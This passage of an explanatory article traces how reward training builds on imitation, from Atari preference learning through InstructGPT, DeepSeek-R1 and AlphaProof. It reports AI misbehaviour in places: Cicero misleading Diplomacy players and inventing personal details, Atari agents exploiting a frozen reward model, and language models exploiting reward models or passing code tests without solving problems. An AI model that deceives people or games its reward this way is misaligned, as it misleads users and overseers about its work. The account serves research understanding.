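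The remark about the girlfriend was false, but it probably came from imitation rather than strategy. Brown and colleagues report that the dialogue model tended to invent details about its personal life because players in the training data often discussed theirs. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this.

The evidence supports Meta's description only for messages about the current turn's orders, and only at the time Cicero wrote them. Even for those messages, the filter missed about a third of contradictions in testing. The critics' examples show that Cicero misled people, but there are too few to show how often. Training Cicero's dialogue without reward did not prevent this, because reward still shaped the plans its messages were meant to support, and the people whose messages it imitated had often been deceptive.

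## From Atari games to InstructGPT: rewards learned from human preferences

In RLHF, unlike in Cicero's training, reward shapes the wording itself, and that reward comes from a model of human preferences. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had tried such rewards on simulated robots and Atari video games before OpenAI applied them to text. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) is the Atari work closest to the later recipe. The agent first imitated recorded human play. A second network then learned to score behavior from pairwise comparisons, and the agent was trained with RL on those scores.

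Atari games also keep score. The researchers hid this score from the agent, so they could use it to check whether a higher learned reward meant better play.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

The reward model follows *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better one. This method suits tasks in which people recognize good behavior but cannot demonstrate it or write a formula for it. For example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

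Let R₁ and R₂ be the rewards that the model predicts for two clips, added up over each clip. The method assumes that a person prefers the first clip with probability

P = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce

−[ μ·log P + (1 − μ)·log(1 − P) ]

where μ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and ½ if they judged the clips equal. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings. A reward difference of 1 means that people should choose the better clip 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten. The predicted probability therefore never exceeds 95 percent, and a single slip cannot push the rewards to extremes.

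With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results in Atari were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, but in the racing game Enduro it did better than the same algorithm trained on the game's score. The score rewards passing other cars, which random driving rarely achieves, while people also gave credit for getting closer to them.

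### Demonstrations first

Christiano and colleagues' agents started from random behavior. Ibarz and colleagues saw two problems with this. An agent that explores badly produces clips with little to choose between, and comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour. Demonstrations help with both. The training ran as follows:

1. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game.
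2. The agent learned to imitate these recordings.
3. The agent played, and an annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from its games.
4. The reward model learned from the comparisons.
5. The agent trained on the predicted reward for 100,000 steps. The annotator then compared new clips, and the reward model learned from these too. This step repeated 500 times, with fewer new comparisons as training went on.

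A full run used 6,800 comparisons. In most experiments the annotator was a program that chose whichever clip had earned more points in the game. This made it easier to run many experiments, and the researchers repeated some of them with human annotators.

The agent learned a value for each action, not a probability, so another term kept it near human play instead of a KL penalty. Throughout RL, this term pushed the value of the demonstrator's action above those of the alternatives by a fixed margin in situations that the demonstrations covered. Gradually removing the term improved performance in Enduro, where the demonstrator was weak, but reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the demonstrations were essential. OpenAI later faced the same trade-off when choosing how fast to lower the weight of VPT's KL penalty.

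### Results in nine games

The table compares the average scores of the demonstrator, the agent trained on a learned reward, and an agent trained with the same algorithm on the game's true score.

| Game | Demonstrator | Learned reward | True score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
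| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues report that about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. The clear exception was Private Eye, where training on preferences seriously hurt performance unless the researchers added automatic comparisons that always ranked a clip from a demonstration above a clip from the agent's early play. The scores in the table are from agents trained with these automatic comparisons.

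Demonstrations mattered most where exploration is hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, preferences alone led to no progress at all.

The paper describes play in Pong and Enduro as superhuman. In Pong the standard was low, since the demonstrator lost by an average of eight points. In six of the other seven games, the agent scored well below its demonstrator. Imitation did even worse in most of them, so the gains over imitation do not show that the agent had mastered these games.

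### What happened when the labels stopped

Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward model from each game's most successful run and trained a new agent on it. This brought no significant improvement in any game, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward kept rising while their true score fell.

The reward models tended to be more accurate over long stretches of play than over short ones, and Ibarz and colleagues explain that an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. In normal training, this behavior soon appears in the clips sent for comparison, and the annotator can mark it as bad. Scores sometimes dipped while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but the researchers found no persistent exploitation as long as labeling continued. Christiano and colleagues had seen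 a similar failure in Pong when all the comparisons came from the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same volley endlessly.

Continued labeling corrects the reward model only if the annotator judges well. A program with access to the true score did most of the labeling, but the human annotators made errors that more labels of the same kind would not have corrected. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive.

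### The penalty's route from control theory

The KL penalty in RLHF therefore did not come from these Atari agents. Korbak and colleagues trace it to *KL control*, a branch of control theory associated with Emanuel Todorov and Bert Kappen. Researchers in that field call the reference policy a *prior*, and it does not have to be based on human behavior. One earlier method used the agent's policy from the previous round of training, and another used a policy that gave all actions equal probability.

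*Sequence Tutor*, the melody program described earlier, used a frozen copy of its imitation-trained network as the prior, to keep RL from overwriting what the network had learned. Jaques and colleagues first posted the paper in 2016. Researchers working on translation and dialogue had already applied RL to networks that started from imitation, but they had let RL overwrite what the networks had learned.

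Their objective was equivalent to the one in the first section. They also tried a simpler version that only adds log π₀(a) to the reward. Without the entropy bonus that a KL penalty includes, the best policy always chooses the same note in a given situation, which is a drawback because a useful music program has to write more than one tune. In a listening study, people rated the melodies from *Sequence Tutor* as significantly more pleasing than those from imitation alone.

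*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) applied the method to conversation. Its chatbots learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations and could not try out new replies during training. RL tends to go wrong in this setting because the agent may overrate replies that the recordings do not cover, and it cannot try them to correct the error. A penalty for diverging from a pretrained dialogue model kept the chatbots' replies realistic.

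Jaques and colleagues based their reward on signs that people gave without being asked, such as positive sentiment and long conversations. They argued that asking users for explicit ratings would not scale. OpenAI adopted their penalty but paid people to make explicit comparisons.

### GPT-2: the penalty meets the reward model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) combined the learned reward with the KL penalty to fine-tune GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. People picked the best of four possible continuations of a text, and the reward model learned from these choices.

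For a prompt x and a response y, the full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Training can therefore apply the penalty one token at a time, even though the reward model scores only the finished response. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats over 24 tokens. That is about 0.42 nats per token, so each token the trained model chose was typically 1.5 times as likely under that model as under the original. Over the whole response, these factors multiply to about 22,000.

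Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It encourages randomness, it keeps the model within the range where the reward model's scores are valid, and it is part of the task definition in two of the four tasks. In those two, people judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

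Without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!" An entropy bonus in place of the penalty also produced nonsense, because randomness alone did not keep the model near human writing. VPT's developers replaced their entropy bonus with a KL penalty for a similar reason.

An accident showed that the penalty does little beyond keeping the text natural. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, but the model was still pulled toward natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. Without the penalty, the reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish instead of fluent text. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

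On the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough for labelers to prefer the trained model's text to the original model's 86 to 88 percent of the time. Summarization went less well. With 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71 percent of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98 percent in those of news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news.

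Copying made the summaries accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers who worked quickly also favored it because it is easy to check. When RL started from a model that had first imitated human summaries, copying fell to 6 and 30 percent, but the summaries had more factual errors and labelers liked them less.

Ziegler and colleagues initially collected labels throughout RL, as in the Atari work, and found this important for summarization. But the software was complicated, and they often detected bad labeling only after a run had ended, so they recommended collecting labels in large batches and keeping the reward model fixed between batches. A reward model fixed in this way resembles the one that failed in three of the Atari games, so more depends on the penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable.

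### Better labels and a supervised start

Stiennon and colleagues applied these lessons to summarizing Reddit posts. They collected labels in batches, trained the labelers carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. RL started from a model trained to imitate human summaries, which also served as the reference policy. The network that estimates future reward had its own weights, because sharing weights with the pretrained policy could partly destroy that policy early in RL.

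Their two reasons for the penalty, described earlier, match the first two that Ziegler and colleagues gave. The third probably no longer applied, because labelers now judged the quality of the whole summary.

The results were much stronger. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. The RL models wrote longer summaries, which accounts for part of such gains. The comparison also favors RL because the imitation model learned from summaries written by ordinary Reddit users, as the researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality examples.

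The penalty was still necessary. As the researchers weakened it, people first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less. Later researchers measured how this effect varies with the size of the reward model and the strength of the training.

Because this reward model predicts human choices, β sets how strongly the best policy amplifies human preferences. If people prefer answer a to answer b three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and the predicted reward for a is higher by log 3. By the formula in the first section, the best policy at β = 1 multiplies the reference policy's odds of a over b by exactly 3. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so a moderate human preference becomes a near certainty. This holds only if the rewards aren't rescaled after training. Stiennon and colleagues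 only shifted them by a constant, but Ziegler and colleagues rescaled them.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI extended the method from summaries to general instructions with InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs. Training had three steps:

1. GPT-3, a pretrained language model, learned to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts.
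2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers each. A reward model learned from every pair within each ranking.
3. RL trained the imitation model on about 31,000 further prompts, with a KL penalty on every token.

The only reason Ouyang and colleagues give for the penalty is to limit over-optimization of the reward model. They note that developers can repeat the last two steps with fresh comparisons, but most of the comparisons in their own study were of answers from imitation models.

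The penalty did not prevent every loss. After RL, the model did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and translation. The researchers therefore mixed ordinary pretraining into RL and maximized

E[ r(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ·E[ log π(text) ]

where the second average is over GPT-3's pretraining text and γ sets its weight. The two terms pull toward human writing in different directions of KL divergence. The first contains the reverse KL from the imitation model. The second, like any supervised training, keeps down the forward KL from the training text to the model.

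Mixing in pretraining updates reduced the drops in performance on all the tests, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some. On the two reading tests used to compare methods, a suitable pretraining weight γ reversed the drops while barely lowering the reward. A larger KL penalty weight β never fully reversed them and lowered the reward significantly. Using GPT-3 as the reference policy gave similar results.

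This is probably because the penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts during RL, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts seldom require. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text. The Atari agents' extra term also used the original human data rather than situations the agent reached by itself. Google DeepMind later mixed pretraining data into SIMA 2's imitation stage for a similar purpose.

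In InstructGPT's best-known result, labelers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 had such examples. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

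This result reflects imitation as well as RL, because GPT-3 was a base model and InstructGPT had also learned to imitate example answers. Labelers' ratings rose when GPT-3 received examples in its prompt, again with imitation, and again with RL. The result also concerns usefulness on customers' prompts more than knowledge or reasoning. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

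The training took little computation for so large a change in ratings. For the 175-billion-parameter model, pretraining used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, imitation used 4.9, and RL used 60, less than 2 percent as much as pretraining.

### Who took what from whom

The reward model has the clearest link to games. Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF was originally developed for simple simulated robots and Atari games, and cite both Atari papers. Ziegler and colleagues say they follow Christiano and colleagues in asking people to choose among outputs. Stiennon and colleagues describe a weaker connection, calling the Atari work a related line of research and tracing their reward model to methods for ranking search results.

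Several people also worked on both sides:

| Researcher | Atari and robots | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Christiano and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues; Stiennon and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei | Christiano and colleagues; Ibarz and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues; Stiennon and colleagues |
| Jan Leike | Christiano and colleagues; Ibarz and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
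| Tom Brown | Christiano and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Geoffrey Irving | Ibarz and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues |

The penalty's history is equally well documented, but it can be traced to work on music and dialogue. Ziegler and colleagues credit two papers by Jaques and colleagues, one on music and one on dialogue. Stiennon and colleagues credit the dialogue paper, and the RL stage in Ouyang and colleagues follows Stiennon and colleagues.

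The practice of training first by imitation and then by reward has no single source. Language researchers had precedents in their own field. In 2015, before the AlphaGo paper appeared, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues trained text-generating networks by imitation and then gradually introduced a reward for translation quality. Ziegler and colleagues say their own starting point came from advances in language-model pretraining.

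AlphaGo's documented influence on RLHF is indirect and slight. In the Atari work, Christiano and colleagues cite it as an example of starting RL from demonstrations, and Ibarz and colleagues mention its pretraining on human games. However, Ibarz and colleagues took their method for learning from demonstrations from another DeepMind project, which had also used Atari. Ziegler and colleagues cite both Atari papers but neither AlphaGo nor AlphaStar. A missing citation is weak evidence of a lack of influence, since everyone in the field knew about AlphaGo, and its success may have encouraged researchers to try RL on other problems.

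The AlphaStar team seems to have developed its penalty independently of Ziegler and colleagues, since the two penalties differ in name, direction and purpose. DeepMind announced AlphaStar in January 2019 and published the full paper that October, a month after Ziegler and colleagues' paper. Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar's penalty as distillation, probably used forward KL, and needed it mainly to keep human strategies available for exploration. Ziegler and colleagues took a reverse KL penalty from control theory and used it largely to protect against errors in a learned reward. The two lines of work may have stayed separate even within OpenAI. When its researchers built VPT in 2022, they cited AlphaStar for the penalty, although their colleagues had been using one on language models for three years.

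## Reasoning models: rewards from answers that can be checked

The Atari and summarization experiments showed that reward models become unreliable on unfamiliar behavior. Mathematics problems with known answers largely avoid this difficulty, because a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one, much as the rules of Go determine who has won. The comparison works just as well on answers unlike anything a person would write. Developers have used such verifiable rewards to train *reasoning models*, language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

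*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of the most detailed published accounts of this training. It describes R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, and R1, which alternated between imitation and RL.

### R1-Zero and the group-relative update

The name R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. R1-Zero instead started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek left out only the supervised fine-tuning, because the researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero is therefore closer to the original AlphaGo in its reliance on human data.

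DeepSeek's reward had two equally weighted parts. One was for a correct result, which a program checked against an answer key or by running test cases on the model's code. The other was for separating the reasoning from the final answer in a required format. DeepSeek used no reward model for reasoning tasks because it had found that the model being trained tends to exploit one during long training runs.

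The training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question, 16 in this case. Each answer with reward r then receives an *advantage*

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

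The update makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if negative. This is close to AlphaGo's policy gradient, with A in place of the game result z, so it reinforces a lucky guess just as AlphaGo's update reinforced a blunder in a won game. The main difference is that an answer has to do better than the model's other attempts at the same question, whereas AlphaGo had to beat an opponent. A self-play opponent improves along with the agent, but a fixed set of questions gets easier as the model learns.

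R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps and generated about 5.3 million answers, roughly four times the number of games in AlphaGo's RL stage. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent, well above the average human competitor's score.

Tasks are less like games when a program can only partly check the answers. DeepSeek excluded proofs from its mathematics questions because their correctness is hard to determine. Its 22,000 science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess could be right up to a quarter of the time. Test cases for code can also miss errors, so a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem.

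### Why R1 went back to imitation

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Its reward depended only on the result and the format, so training did not favor readable reasoning. The negotiation programs that preceded Cicero had drifted into unintelligible language for a similar reason.

DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

1. The base model imitated a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most of these "cold-start" examples began as correct answers from R1-Zero, which people and another language model then rewrote in a more natural style.
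2. RL used the same kinds of reward as R1-Zero, plus a reward for the share of words in the intended language.
3. The model imitated a larger set of examples, covering writing and other general tasks as well as reasoning.
4. A second round of RL combined program-checked rewards with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The table gives scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each stage. AIME and the Chinese olympiad CNMO test mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions. ArenaHard uses another language model to judge the model's answers to users' requests.

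| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Imitation contributed most to the model's ability to follow instructions, while the first round of RL mainly improved its reasoning. The AIME score also rose from 15.6 percent for the base model to 59 percent after stage 1, but the training examples for that stage came largely from a model that had already learned from reward, rather than from ordinary human demonstrations.

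R1 ended up below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA Diamond. This fits the researchers' suspicion that human-style reasoning can limit a model's performance, but the evidence is weak because the two models also differed in their training questions and maximum answer length. In a separate test, the language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read. Han and colleagues faced a similar choice with their StarCraft II agent, but kept the stronger version over the more human-like one.

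DeepSeek could also train for longer on program-checked rewards than on preference-based ones. R1-Zero trained on program-checked rewards for all 10,400 steps. In R1's last stage, the researchers used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that training on them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

### A reference policy that moves

DeepSeek kept the KL penalty when training R1-Zero, even though there was no reward model for the policy to exploit. The penalty's weight β was 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference policy with the current model. Guo and colleagues explain that a model trained for thousands of steps can move far from where it started, and that updating the reference balances exploration and training stability.

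If training reaches the best policy for each reference, the formula from the first section gives π₀·exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to one, after the first round. With that policy as the new reference, the second round gives π₀·exp(2r/β), and n rounds give the same policy as a single round with the weight β/n. With resets, the penalty therefore limits how far the model moves in each round but not in total. In AlphaStar, the reference was the policy trained on human games throughout. After a few resets in R1-Zero, the reference was a recent version of the model, so the penalty no longer did much to keep the model close to human writing.

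Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University dropped the penalty in *DAPO* (2025). They argued that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. Their model scored 50 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 47 percent for a DeepSeek model trained from the same base model, and needed half as many training steps.

That result does not measure the effect of removing the penalty, because the researchers report no run that differs only in the penalty. They started with a plain version of GRPO, which scored 30 percent, and added other changes one at a time. The largest gain, from 42 to 50 percent, came when they added a rule that skips questions on which the model's answers are all correct or all wrong. AlphaStar's matchmaking similarly favored opponents that an agent did not already beat easily.

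Even without the KL penalty, GRPO limits how far the model moves in each update through *clipping*, which stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set proportion from the policy that wrote the answers. With a typical limit of 20 percent, an update can raise a probability of 0.01 only to about 0.012, while a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28 percent to give unlikely tokens more room to grow. Because clipping applies to each update separately, many small updates can still add up to a large change in the model.

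NVIDIA kept the penalty in its ProRL recipe and in the closely related one in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). Its researchers observed that arguments for removing the penalty often concern base models. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1, so further training risked losing more ability. They used a very small β of 0.0001 and found that it helped keep the model's outputs from becoming too uniform. When progress stalled or scores on a validation set fell, they reset the reference model and cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates.

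NVIDIA's first training run became unstable near its end. After a reset, the second run used the same settings and scores improved again. This is the report's clearest evidence that resets help, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new reference model and how much from clearing the optimizer. Later resets often coincided with other changes, such as new data or more answers per question. The finished model improved on its starting point by 14.7 percent in mathematics, 13.9 percent in coding and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles, but those gains reflect the whole training process, not just the resets.

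Han and colleagues' StarCraft II agent also improved faster when a recent copy of itself was used as a second reference. *EMA Policy Gradient* applies a smoother version of this idea to language models, using a moving average of the model's weights as the reference.

### Why resets might help

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the route training takes can affect the final policy. A weak penalty from the start may therefore not produce the same policy as many resets, as it would if the result depended only on β/n. In the simplest case, an update raises the score that determines each answer's probability in proportion to the answer's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A common, fairly good answer can therefore gain faster than a rare, excellent one and crowd it out. The average reward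 keeps rising, but the model almost stops producing the best answer and so has little chance to learn from it.

Huang and colleagues construct an example in which the base model finds the best answer within six attempts on average, yet basic policy-gradient training needs exponentially many steps to learn it. A KL penalty toward the base model does not help, because a strong penalty would keep the model from improving enough, and a weak one starts to pull it back only after the best answer has become extremely rare. With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round without limiting the final result.

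The example depends on graded rewards. If answers to a single question are only right or wrong, the average reward equals the probability of a right answer, so one cannot fall while the other rises. A model that uses one network for many questions could still lose its ability on some of them as its average improves. The theorem is a reason to take resets seriously, but it does not establish that training like R1-Zero's would fail without them.

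Penalties can also stabilize training when there is no human behavior to preserve. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch with GRPO collapsed when the reward came only at the end and there was no KL penalty. A penalty for moving away from the policy that had generated the current batch of answers prevented this, though its main purpose was to allow several updates on each batch.

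### Two estimates of the same divergence

The effect of the penalty also depends on how trainers estimate the KL divergence, as the first section noted for the usual estimate, K1. DeepSeek used an alternative, K3. For a token sampled from the current policy π, the two are

K1 = log( π / π₀ )

K3 = π₀/π − 1 − log( π₀/π )

K1 and K3 both average to the reverse KL divergence. K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1, which can be negative for a single token even though the divergence cannot. Trainers can subtract either estimate from the reward, as Ouyang and colleagues did with K1 for InstructGPT, or add it directly to the loss, as DeepSeek did with K3.

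Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters:

| Estimate | Where it enters | Average effect | Training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | The intended reverse KL penalty | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | None | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 | Reward | A distorted penalty | Complete or partial collapse |
| K3 | Loss | A forward KL penalty on each token | Stable |

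The last row follows from the gradient of K3. With the sampled tokens held fixed, this gradient is −(π₀/π)·∂log π plus a term that averages to zero. Averaging over tokens drawn from π cancels the π in the denominator and leaves −Σ π₀·∂log π, which is the gradient of the forward KL. DeepSeek's penalty, though written as a reverse KL, therefore pushes the model in the same direction as VPT's penalty and probably AlphaStar's.

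Putting K1 in the reward gave better results than the other stable method. For the 7-billion-parameter model at β = 0.05, average scores were 6 percent higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19 percent higher on college science, which the training had not covered. For the other model, the gains were 16 and 4 percent. Both methods scored higher with a smaller β.

DeepSeek kept the penalty out of the reward because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a penalty in the reward adds up over the whole answer, which may discourage long reasoning. Shah and colleagues limited answers in these experiments to 1,024 tokens, whereas R1-Zero could write up to 65,536. Their comparison therefore does not settle whether putting K1 in the reward would suit a model like R1-Zero.

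The penalty was more useful when training was *asynchronous*, meaning that the model learned from answers it had written several updates earlier. Developers often train large models this way to save time. In these runs, training became unstable without a penalty, while both K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept it stable.

### What developers disclose

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) still uses a KL estimate, K3, but corrects it for the difference between the policy that wrote an answer and the policy being trained. It also excludes low-scoring answers on which the two policies differ too much.

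Lambert's examples from 2026, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, list no KL penalty, but a recipe can have the effect of one without listing it. Taking logarithms of the best policy from the first section gives

β·log( π / π₀ ) = r − β·log Z

According to Huang and colleagues, the methods behind the 2025 Kimi models train the policy to satisfy an equation of this kind, which amounts to a KL penalty with regular resets. They find little consensus among developers of the leading open models, even on which objective to optimize. It is harder to find out how companies train models whose weights they do not release. *DAPO* complained in 2025 that OpenAI had concealed key details of how it trained its reasoning model o1.

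### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's method of learning from search. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step, so a wrong argument cannot earn a reward by reaching the right conclusion. This lets AlphaProof train on the kind of problem that DeepSeek had to exclude. The influence of the game programs on AlphaProof is well documented. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe it as inspired by AlphaZero, and several of them, including David Silver and Thomas Hubert, had worked on AlphaZero.

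In Lean, a position is a list of what is known and what remains to be proved, and a move is a *tactic*, a short command that advances the proof. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Training went through these stages:

1. The network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It imitated people on about 300,000 pairs of positions and tactics from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs.
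3. A version of Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements with a tree search. The network then learned to predict the tactics in the proofs that succeeded.

The third stage was necessary because a prover needs a supply of different problems, whereas AlphaZero could begin every game from the same board. Faulty translations did little harm, since AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a statement that misrepresented the original problem. Another program chose which statements to attempt, favoring new ones and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time.

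Imitation took only about 10 days of computing on a single TPU, Google's AI chip, while translation took about 100,000 such days and RL about 80,000. Human proofs still made up 10 percent of every batch in the RL stage. Ouyang and colleagues had mixed human text into RL in much the same way for InstructGPT.

AlphaProof can also train on a single hard problem. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof repeats its RL on them. Hubert and colleagues compared this with search alone on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates:

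| Average computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

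AlphaProof worked under different conditions from the contestants. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof trained for two to three days on each problem it solved. When a problem required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones before attempting a full proof.

AI systems have since moved from competitions to open research problems. Engineer News (2026) reported in June that AlphaProof's successor, AlphaProof Nexus, had solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

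## How much reward training adds to imitation

The table gives one measured gain for each kind of system. The StarCraft II ratings come from *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), which later tested AlphaStar's imitation agent and its final version against the same opponents.

| System | Measure | Imitation | With reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go: AlphaGo, no search | Win rate against the imitation policy | 50% (by definition) | Over 80% |
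| StarCraft II: AlphaStar | Elo rating | 1,545 | 2,968 |
| Minecraft: Dreamer 4 | Episodes that reach an iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diplomacy: Cicero | Average score against six imitation agents | 25.8% | 32.0% |
| Text: Reddit summaries | Preferred to a human-written summary | 43% | 61% |

These measures can't be compared directly. An item rate depends on the item. RL barely changed how often Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe, because the cloned policy already made one in most episodes. Both versions of Cicero planned ahead, so the Cicero row shows only what RL-trained networks added to planning. A preference rate depends on which texts people compare, and here the imitation model was also ten times larger than the RL model.

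Elo gaps and win rates can be converted into each other. On the usual scale, a player rated d points higher wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 400 Elo points gives odds of 10 to 1, or a win rate of about 91 percent. An 80 percent win rate corresponds to about 240 points. AlphaStar's gain of 1,423 points would mean odds of about 3,600 to 1, but its final version won practically every game in the test, so the results show that the gap is large but not how large. Some papers use other formulas. In AlphaStar's one-map experiment, a gap of 84 points meant winning 58 percent of games, while on the usual scale it would mean 62 percent.

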